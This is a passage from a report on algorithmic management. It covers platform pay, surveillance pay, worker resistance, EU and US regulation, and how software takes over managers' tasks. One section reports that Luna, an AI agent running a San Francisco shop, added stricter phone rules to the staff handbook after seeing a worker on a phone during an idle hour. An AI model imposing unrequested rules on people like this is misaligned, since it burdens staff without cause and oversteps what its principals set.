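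The British records don't settle the question either. Models that Binns and colleagues trained and tested within the same year explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2023 and 89% in 2024, mostly from features of the trip, so personal differences can explain only a limited share. But long trips pay so much more than short ones that a 10% gap between two drivers would hardly affect the result. Uber has the data for a proper test, which would check whether the offers made to many drivers for the same trip at the same moment vary with each driver's history of acceptances.

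Economists who work with platforms emphasise the benefits of flexible work. A 2021 study by Cody Cook and four co-authors, including Uber's chief economist Jonathan Hall, used data on more than a million American drivers from before Uber introduced upfront fares. Women earned about 7% less per hour than men, although neither the pay formula nor the software that assigned trips took account of gender. The researchers attributed the gap to where and when people drove, their experience with the app, and their speed. Women did not seem to earn much less as a result of fitting their hours around their families, which supports the claim that platform work reduces the usual pay penalty for flexible hours. Dubal replies that the formula rewards speed and experience, so the company's choices produced the gap as much as the drivers' did.

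The same study found that experienced drivers earned more, although many drivers believe that Uber favours newcomers. Hourly earnings fell slightly as people worked more hours in a week. Dubal treats this as unfair to those who depend on the app, and it is what one would expect from the formula for groups. But drivers who work longer may have to work quieter hours, which would lower their average hourly earnings under any pay system.

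Flexible hours don't require variable pay. Dubal cites research on Bring Your Package, a delivery company that hired its contractors as employees before a change in California law. The workers kept the flexibility they wanted, and the company did not become less efficient.

### Pay in ordinary employment

There is much less evidence of personalised pay outside platform work. The main source is Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, in which Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón examined 500 companies that sell AI products for managing workers. They judged 20 to be at high risk of producing what they call surveillance pay. Five of these sold to customer service, four to health care, and nine across industries. Sixteen linked their products to payroll or personnel systems.

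Dubal and Negrón inferred the risk from what the products can do, not from observing any worker's pay. A program that scores calls and connects to payroll could set a different wage for each worker every week, but an employer might use it only to check who has earned a standard bonus. Dubal wrote in an earlier article that the practice had already reached health care, but one of the article's examples is hospital software that assigns tasks to porters and nurses and rates their performance, which is different from setting their pay.

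In one documented case in ordinary employment, IBM's union in Japan complained in 2020 that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate staff and decide on raises. IBM later agreed in a settlement to disclose the 40 categories of data involved, according to Fordham Law News. The software influenced what individuals earned, but the case contains no evidence that it estimated the lowest raise each person would accept.

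According to Negrón's later memo, *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), most algorithmic pay-setting happens in more ordinary software. Timekeeping and payroll programs apply rules that edit recorded hours, deduct time automatically or determine who qualifies for a bonus. For example, a program might deduct a 30-minute break from every shift. A nurse on $40 an hour who works through that break five times a week loses $100 a week. Such rules can reduce pay without any personalised estimate of what a worker would accept, and she might notice the loss only by comparing her payslips with her own record of hours.

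None of these sources documents an ordinary employer that sets an individual's wage from a software estimate of the least that person would accept. The practice could exist without researchers having found it, because vendors seldom advertise the ability to cut wages and payroll records are private. But ordinary employers also have less data for making such estimates. A platform may make a driver dozens of offers in a day, whereas an employee typically negotiates a salary on joining and perhaps once a year after that. Personalised pay is therefore most likely to spread first to jobs where workers accept or refuse individual shifts, such as on-demand nursing.

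## How workers and the law limit algorithmic control

Workers have found ways to resist or exploit most of these systems. Kellogg and colleagues call this "algoactivism", which covers refusing to cooperate, using the software's rules to one's own advantage, organising, and going to court.

### What workers do

Workers who know what the software measures can sometimes give it data that favours them. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside Whole Foods shops and Amazon delivery stations. Amazon's software seemed to prefer the nearest driver, and a phone in a tree by the door was closer than one in the car park. The trick took work from other drivers but cost Amazon little, since somebody still delivered the order.

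Other tactics require workers to cooperate. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington switched off their apps together just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage and raised surge pay, and the drivers then logged back in to collect it. Any driver who stayed logged in could pick up a passenger while the others waited.

The #DeclineNow campaign urged couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash to refuse any order worth less than about $7. If a company uses acceptances to learn how little each person will work for, workers can mislead it by refusing low offers together. In the earlier example of two workers who would do the same job for 8 and for 12, the company would have to pay both 12 if they agreed to refuse anything less. But nobody can enforce such an agreement without a union contract. The worker who would accept 8 is better off taking an offer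 of 10 than earning nothing, and couriers who never joined the campaign will accept low offers too.

Sharing information is easier because nobody has to give up a fare. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for very small online tasks, have used a browser extension called Turkopticon to rate clients, who also rate them. One driver's trips reveal little about how Uber splits fares, but the combined records that the 258 British drivers requested from Uber showed that the company's share had changed.

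Drivers who fear losing their accounts have less room to resist. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, summarise research by their organisation, Human Rights Watch, in which drivers in a dozen countries said they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. In its survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

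Unions in Bologna sued the delivery company Deliveroo over software that gave couriers with better attendance records an earlier choice of shifts. A courier who missed a shift had lower priority in the next round of bookings, whether the reason was oversleeping, illness or a strike. In 2020 a court ruled that this unlawfully penalised workers. Because the software ignored the reason for an absence, it discouraged strikes without singling out strikers.

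Organised couriers have also turned to legislators. In October 2026, fourteen Greek delivery unions jointly submitted demands for stronger protection to a government committee, as Simits (2026) reports in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*.

### Consultation before a system starts

Consultation lets workers object to a system before it is in use. In Germany, an employer needs the consent of the works council, an elected body that represents staff, before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Most German workplaces have no works council, although large ones usually do.

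Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran a laboratory experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms to test what such talks can achieve. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

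Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as evidence that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on participants' opinions of a simulated design rather than measurements from an installed system. Three firms in one country are also a small sample, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. German works councils have real power, so managers there have a reason to compromise that managers elsewhere may lack.

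The evidence from across Europe is indirect. Mariscal De Gante Martin and colleagues think labour market institutions explain why the link between algorithmic management and poor job quality is largely confined to Central and Eastern Europe. EU data protection law can't explain the difference by itself, because the same text applies throughout the EU. If institutions are the reason, the difference probably comes from national ones, such as unions, works councils and labour inspectors, or from how strictly regulators enforce EU rules.

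Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no influence over it, and that collective bargaining should cover the system's design as well as its introduction.

### Who European law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any organisation that processes personal data, so it protects freelancers as well as employees. But it is mainly a privacy law. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

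The Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with work more directly but applies only to digital labour platforms, through which about 43 million people in the EU work. Its rules on algorithms also protect genuinely self-employed people. The directive makes employee status easier to claim: if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli report a Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one worker in five as self-employed. These workers go without protections such as the minimum wage.

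An EU directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Until they do, a worker normally can't rely on it in court against a private company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met this directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

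Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had urged the federal government to present one and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted couriers in food delivery, where subcontracting is a structural problem. A presumption of employment helps couriers less when their legal employer is a small subcontractor instead of the platform that runs the app.

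The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that miss such deadlines. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that some unions warn several countries plan to weaken existing labour law while implementing the new EU law.

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, covers ordinary employers. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

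Even after 2027, much of the software that manages workers may fall outside the high-risk rules because it isn't AI in the legal sense. For example, a program that issues a warning to anyone who misses a fixed target three times only applies a rule that a person wrote. Dispatch software that matches drivers to passengers by distance alone might also fall outside the rules, since it doesn't consider behaviour or traits.

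### What employers must disclose

Under the GDPR, workers can demand a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. If a company makes significant decisions by software alone, it also has to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that companies have to explain in plain terms which personal data they used and how. They need not hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula is not a good enough explanation. It might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. For instance, a driver could learn that the company closed her account because her rating was 4.57, and that it would have stayed open at 4.6.

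Companies often object that such information is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a regulator or judge must see the disputed information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access, so a company can't settle the matter by invoking secrecy.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to disclose more, without the worker having to ask. By the first working day, a platform must describe in writing what it monitors, which kinds of decision its software makes or supports, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Before making significant changes, it must inform and consult workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact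 each other, which makes organising easier for people who never meet at a workplace.

The directive also bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state or on their private conversations, and from using data to predict whether someone will join a union.

In ordinary employment, the AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. Since 2021, Spain has gone further by requiring every employer with a works council to tell the council the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The Spanish rule can therefore apply to the rotas and productivity scores that the directive leaves out.

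### When a person must decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. An employer can therefore score workers with software and dismiss the lowest scorers, as long as a person really makes the decision.

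Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, brought cases in the Amsterdam courts that tested how much human involvement keeps a decision from being fully automated. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud. In 2021 the district court ruled that these decisions were not fully automated, accepting Uber's explanation that members of its risk team had to approve each deactivation. The court of appeal disagreed in April 2023. It called the staff's involvement "not much more than a purely symbolic act", because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or considered and had not heard from the drivers first.

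The same court also ordered both companies to explain more about their software, including Ola's fraud scores and the profiles it used to distribute trips. The district court had already ruled in 2021 that Ola made automated decisions when software deducted penalties from drivers' pay without human involvement.

Software that only gives advice can also fall under Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to a performance score that managers nearly always follow. Employers could reply that their managers know the workers, whereas a bank usually knows an applicant only through documents. That defence would be weaker in a warehouse where the manager sees little except the software's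 alert.

For platforms, the directive removes much of this uncertainty. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

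The AI Act's requirements are looser. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but those people do not have to make each decision themselves.

Requiring a human decision improves accuracy only if the person adds information. In the earlier example of flagged workers, a manager who talked to everyone more than doubled the share of correct flags. A manager who approved every flag would change nothing but could sign the same form, so a signature does not show that the manager reviewed anything. The Amsterdam appeal ruling put the burden on the company to show what its reviewers had done, which gives other employers a reason to keep records of their reviews.

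### Who enforces the rules

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under European privacy law according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (European Data Protection Board, 2026) reports that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

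The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber was about €44.5 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the limit was roughly €1.78 billion and that the actual fine was 46% of it. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

This is the largest penalty so far for algorithmic management, but the decision came four years after the violations ended. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, which took their complaints to the French regulator. That regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The money goes to the state, so a driver who lost months of income has to sue separately for compensation. Few drivers can afford that without the support of a union or campaigning organisation.

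The data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR will also enforce the Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithms, with the same maximum fines. National labour authorities will handle disputes over employment status. Market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe, will enforce the AI Act, and employers that break its high-risk rules could face fines of up to 3% of turnover. An employee with a complaint about one piece of software may have to work out which of the three authorities is responsible.

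### American laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. States have instead regulated particular practices, and some of the most important laws are recent.

| Practice | State | What the company must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse quotas | California; New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have similar laws | Give workers their quotas in writing, and set none that prevents breaks or use of the toilet; on request, provide 90 days of the worker's own speed data | 2022 in California |
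| Work schedules | Oregon | Give 14 days' notice and extra pay for late changes, in retail, hospitality and food firms with 500 or more employees | 2018, with the full 14 days since 2020 |
| AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Illinois | Tell workers that it uses AI, and avoid discriminatory effects | January 2026 |
| Automated employment decisions | California, under privacy regulations | Give notice and explain decisions; in many cases, allow workers to opt out or appeal to a person | January 2027 |
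| Automated decisions on jobs, loans and other important matters | Colorado | Give notice, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review | January 2027 |
| Ride-hailing pay and deactivation | Colorado | Tell drivers what the passenger paid and what they received; publish deactivation rules and hear appeals | 2025 |

The warehouse laws led to a dispute over what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses, because it had not given workers written quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers against the performance of their whole site. The Commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Workers can plan less easily for a target that depends on their colleagues' speed than for a fixed one, so exempting such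 targets would defeat the purpose of disclosure.

Oregon is the only state with a general scheduling law, though cities including New York, Chicago, Seattle and Los Angeles have their own. Some other states forbid their cities to pass one. The Gap trial suggests that some shops could gain from steadier shifts even without a law, but it tested voluntary practices, not the effect of fines or extra pay.

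American laws on automated decisions have the same problem as Article 22, where the word "solely" leaves unclear how much human involvement exempts a decision. New York City has required annual bias audits of hiring and promotion software since 2023, but only for tools that replace a human decision or substantially assist it. Of the 391 employers that Wright and colleagues (2024) checked in *Null Compliance*, just 18 had published an audit. Some of the others probably didn't use such software, but outsiders couldn't tell, because each employer decides for itself whether its tools are covered. California's regulations define human involvement more strictly, requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

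The broadest state measures have been vetoed or narrowed. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, arguing that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. Colorado passed the most ambitious state law on automated decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with the narrower version in the table.

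Bills on personalised pay have done no better. A Colorado proposal to stop companies from using surveillance data to set individual wages failed in 2025. A federal bill with a similar aim, which Representative Greg Casar introduced the same year, has not become law. New York City instead sets a minimum payment per trip that accounts for the time drivers spend waiting. Uber can still pay two drivers differently, but the minimum limits how little the worse-paid one can earn. Regulators can also enforce it without proving what the software inferred about each driver, which a ban on personalised pay would require.

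### The dispute over new rules

The main proposal in Europe is the Quality Jobs Act, in which the Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary employment. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. The Commission had not published it by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to EFBWW, a European federation of construction unions. After the Commission adopts the proposal, Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text.

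Unions want rules that cover all workers and all software, with or without AI. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reform, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). The article describes workers who don't know how software judges them and supervisors who can't explain it. Aloisi and De Stefano propose minimum rights that would meet many of the unions' concerns. Employers would have to assess the risks before installing a system, offer independent human review and suspend systems that do harm. They would also remain responsible for software they buy, so a manager couldn't blame the vendor for a wrongful warning.

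BusinessEurope, the largest European employers' federation, opposes new legislation. Employers argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and health and safety law already cover the main risks, and that more rules would slow the adoption of useful technology, especially in small firms. They also prefer to settle the details with unions in each country or industry, because conditions differ. Some add that detailed disclosure would help people cheat, a fair concern for fraud checks.

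Employers' argument that existing law is enough is weak. Outside platform work, no EU law requires a store to tell its staff how a simple scheduling program works or to justify the pace that a scanner sets. Health and safety law requires employers to assess risks such as stress, but it gives workers no specific right to information about the software that causes the stress.

They have a stronger argument about breadth. A law as broad as the OECD's definition could require a bakery with six employees to assess the risks of its electronic time clock. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the heavier duties to particular uses, such as evaluating workers, disciplining them and setting their pace, and requiring only a notice for other uses.

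Human review would probably burden employers less than the dispute suggests. Only 2% of companies in the October 2026 Eurobarometer fully automate their decisions, so most could keep their current arrangements if their managers really consider the cases. Bargaining could be a greater burden, since it takes time and may delay a system or change its design. German experience offers some reassurance, because works councils there can block monitoring technology, yet German workplaces in ESENER are slightly more likely than the EU average to use software to allocate or monitor work. That may be because German workplaces are larger, and the figures don't show which systems employers gave up because they expected an objection.

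## Which of a manager's tasks software takes over

A law that requires a person to make the final decision assumes that a manager still has the time and knowledge to make it. Software has taken over some of a manager's tasks almost completely and has hardly changed others. The table divides a manager's job into nine tasks and shows what software commonly does for each in firms that use it.

| Task | What software does in 2026 | What a person still does |
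|---|---|---|
| Allocating work | Assigns jobs and drafts rotas, often with no approval on platforms and in warehouses | Sets the rules and costs, and handles events that the data misses |
| Checking work | Counts scans, times tasks and scores calls | Finds out why a number is low, and judges work that leaves little record |
| Relaying information | Summarises documents and drafts reports | Decides what matters and who needs to know |
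| Answering questions | Answers many technical and how-to questions | Settles priorities and grants exceptions |
| Appraising | Calculates ratings and can draft reviews | Makes the final judgement in most ordinary jobs |
| Coaching | Suggests wording or code while someone works | Builds trust, and advises on careers |
| Settling conflicts | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Hiring | Advertises jobs, screens applications and holds first interviews | Usually evaluates the interviews and chooses |
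| Answering for results | Keeps records | All of it |

Few studies measure how many hours managers spend on each task before and after their firm adopts AI. Most evidence comes from logs of particular kinds of work and from managers' own impressions.

### Allocating and checking work

Software has gone furthest in allocating and checking work because it can do both with data that firms already collect. In the OECD's employer survey, 60% of managers said such tools had improved their decisions. The OECD links this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy.

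The gain in autonomy seems to contradict the research on Amazon in Britain, where managers mostly carried out decisions based on data analytics, but this may be because the two groups have different jobs. A mid-level manager who can look up figures without asking another department gains some freedom, while a warehouse supervisor who receives a list of low scores may lose some.

Nobody checked whether the decisions were actually better, and people can misjudge this. Merchants at a car parts retailer reduced its profits by overriding its stocking software, presumably thinking they were improving matters. Managers also disagree about whether software reduces bias. Those in the United States commonly believe it does, while those in Europe and Japan are more likely to think it has no effect or increases it.

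Of the managers surveyed, 60% reported a greater need for skills such as interpreting data and solving problems, and only 3% reported a smaller need, which suggests that the software does not simply do their analysis for them. A store manager who used to write the rota by hand, for example, now has to work out whether a strange forecast reflects a real change in demand or a mistake in the data.

### Relaying information and answering questions

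Middle managers pass targets down and results up, and reconcile figures from different departments. In *AI agents need middle managers too*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee (2026) argues that the roles built around this work must change as the cost of moving and reconciling information falls sharply.

So far, AI seems to save time mainly on work people do alone. Frequent users told the polling company Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration. Even if AI cuts the time to write an update from thirty minutes to five, colleagues still have to read it, and departments that disagree about what it means still have to meet.

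When software speeds up preparation, work can move from managers to their staff. In an interview for Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025), Edwige Sacco of the consulting firm KPMG said that junior staff used to take five hours to compile and review what a client had told them, and now take three. She expects them to come to a meeting as well prepared as a manager used to be. Managers spend less time teaching the firm's methods and more time talking to clients. This is one executive's account, and her job is to promote such changes.

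The largest study of how AI affects coordination is about open-source software, which developers write together in public. Manuel Hoffmann and four co-authors examined GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. GitHub, which hosts most of this work, released Copilot to the public in June 2022 and gave it free to developers who maintained the most important projects. It chose these projects by ranking them with a secret formula and setting a cut-off. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so comparing their developers comes close to a randomised trial.

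The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025) covers 50,032 developers in one version and 187,489 in another, with the same main results. For developers who qualified for free access to an AI coding assistant, coding's share of recorded activity rose by 5.4 percentage points, or about an eighth, while project management's share fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. Project management included reviewing other people's code, assigning reported problems to someone and planning the project. Developers of lower ability shifted their work the most.

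Developers with free access also worked with about 17 fewer people, from a baseline of 22, and asked others for fewer reviews. Hoffmann told Harvard Business Review that AI can sometimes "replace a manager, mentor, or any other individual" a junior employee might ask for help.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. In the smaller version of the study, free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot in the first year from about 10% to 16%. If Copilot affected only its users, that 16% would have had to cut project management by more than 60 percentage points each to lower the average by 10. But project management made up only about 40% of developers' activity, so something else must have contributed. Copilot users may have left their colleagues with fewer problems to sort out, or the projects on either side of the cut-off may have differed in ways the researchers didn't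 detect.

The study also counts actions, such as closing a reported problem, rather than hours worked. Most importantly, open-source maintainers coordinate volunteers and other companies' staff, whom they can't appraise or dismiss. The results are reasonable evidence that people with an AI assistant ask each other for less help, but weak evidence about how much time this would save a department head.

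### Hiring

Firms have long used software to screen applications, and some now use it to conduct interviews. In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

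Compared with human interviews, the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had not predicted this. Since people made the hiring decisions in every group, the difference probably came from the information the interviews produced.

Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall, though they found the AI less natural. Technical faults disrupted about 7% of AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. AI interviews could still save recruiters time. If a human interview takes 20 minutes and its review takes five, an AI interview with a ten-minute review would reduce the recruiter's work from 25 minutes to ten.

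*Better Together* (2025) reports two further field experiments at a recruitment platform, where some shortlists drew on AI interviews and others on résumés alone. In one experiment, real applicants had to take the AI interview. Human interviewers, who did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted, conducted the final interviews. Candidates from the AI-assisted shortlists passed more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and the larger one is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

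The platform learned the most from AI interviews with junior candidates, whose résumés contain little information. The interviews also shifted some of the work of screening from the firm to applicants, who have to sit through an interview before anyone has looked at them. Some dropped out, and those who stayed seem to have been more motivated to find a job but not necessarily better at interviews.

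*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cites two studies in which applicants rejected by AI reacted better to the company if a human manager then reviewed the decision.

### Coaching and dealing with people

Part of coaching is passing on what the best workers do. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, AI assistance has helped inexperienced customer support agents work more like top performers. Supervisors could teach the same things, but only from the few calls they had time to listen to.

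Software is worse at the parts of a manager's job that depend on relationships. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) asked managers and workers about AI agents that would stand in for a particular manager. Workers welcomed help with paperwork, such as an agent that improved a document before it reached the manager. But one manager warned that if an agent constantly gave orders, workers would "hate it deeply". Participants suggested a protected right to ask to talk to a human.

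They also pointed to a conflict of interest that an estimate of time saved would miss. A manager may see a weekly catch-up as a repetitive task to hand over, while the employee sees it as the main chance to build trust. The participants were discussing a future workplace, so their opinions may change with experience. Still, 32% of managers in the OECD survey reported a greater need for skills such as listening, empathy and conflict resolution. One reason could be that employees who dislike an automated rota have to complain to somebody.

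Some managers do not know who would be responsible if the software were wrong. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers using such tools named unclear accountability as a problem, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic. Suppose a store is short-staffed on a Saturday because headquarters entered the wrong costs, the vendor's forecast was poor and the manager approved the rota without checking it. Customers will blame the manager, who may have had the least influence over the result. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, most often guidelines, but these evidently do not settle who is responsible.

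### An AI agent in charge of a shop

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, has tried giving nearly all of these tasks to one AI agent, called Luna. It gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their wages.

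Luna made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. Checking staff was easier because it could watch them through security cameras. After it saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A human manager might have noticed that there were no customers to serve. One of the company's founders called the incident "dystopian".

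In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written the attendance policy but did not apply it until told to look it up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed and carried out the decision. Andon Labs believes a human manager would have reached the same conclusion sooner.

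Uber's software was automatically closing drivers' accounts, with less human involvement, years before news reports described this case as the first time an AI had fired a person. This case was new in that one system hired, supervised and warned the same employee. Other staff described working for it as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The case shows only that an agent can attempt the whole job, because it involves a single small shop whose owner runs it as an experiment and can tolerate the mistakes.

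### Managers as users and gatekeepers

Managers use AI more than the people they manage do. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders in the United States used it at least a few times a week, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of individual contributors, who manage nobody. In 2023, the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*.

Some of the gap comes from differences in employers and jobs. Among organisations that provide AI tools, 52% of managers and 46% of individual contributors were frequent users in February 2026, a gap of six points instead of ten. Gallup also notes that managers more often work at a desk and do more writing and planning, work that suits current tools.

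In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 American employees, surveyed between 2023 and early 2026, to study what managers contribute. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjusting for demographic differences. Those who received useful feedback at work were more likely to see a clear strategy, which suggests people judge the strategy more by what their manager does than by official announcements. But people who use AI every day may also pay more attention to the strategy, so communication probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point difference.

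Frequent users without a clear strategy reported more burnout than other employees, by 0.115 standard deviations. A clear strategy reduced this difference by 0.074, or about two-thirds. A clear strategy was also associated with a larger gain in engagement among frequent users, of 0.213 standard deviations. That gain shrank to 0.064 when Makridis followed the same people over time, so much of the larger figure seems to reflect differences between people or firms.

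Managers can also slow the adoption of AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about its potential to displace workers, or a placebo video. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which left the average manager who saw it less keen than roughly two-thirds of those who saw the placebo. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, though it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to recommend it.

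Managers who learned about displacement did not plan to replace staff with software, and they lowered their hiring plans by 0.2 standard deviations. They may have become more cautious about the future in general or worried about their own jobs, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Stated intentions also do not always lead to action. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave German tax advisers information about automation, which changed their beliefs and their plans to adopt AI. The study found no effect on hiring in job advertisements over the following months.

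### Checking AI output and supervising agents

A manager who hands a task to AI still has to check the result. Suppose a task takes d minutes to do by hand, checking the AI's version takes c minutes, and a share p of the results are so poor that the manager has to start again. Using AI then takes c + pd minutes on average, so it saves time only if

c < (1 − p)d

If a report takes an hour to write and one AI draft in five is unusable, AI saves time as long as checking a draft takes less than 48 minutes. Checking the layout and a few totals is quick, but checking whether a market analysis has overlooked an important competitor could take nearly as long as writing it. This calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes the manager doesn't notice.

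Managers seem to take this into account. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. A random half read that the work was standardised, and the others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Those who read about complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight more important, but by only 0.15 points. Complex work increases both c and p, so it makes sense to keep a person on it.

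The people who supervise AI agents need not be managers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Of these, 302 chosen at random supervised an AI agent while it handled the chats it was suited to, and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba extended the system to all its customer service workers.

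For chats that the AI agent could handle, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, whether the agent or the worker conducted them. This avoids punishing workers for using the agent, but it also gives them a reason to rush the chats they supervise, even when a closer look would catch a mistake. Paying call-centre staff for speed has the same drawback.

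## How cheaper supervision changes the shape of the firm

Saving managers time does not by itself reduce the number of managers. A firm can let them spend the time on other work, such as meeting clients, or it can give each manager more people to supervise and employ fewer managers.

### The arithmetic of spans

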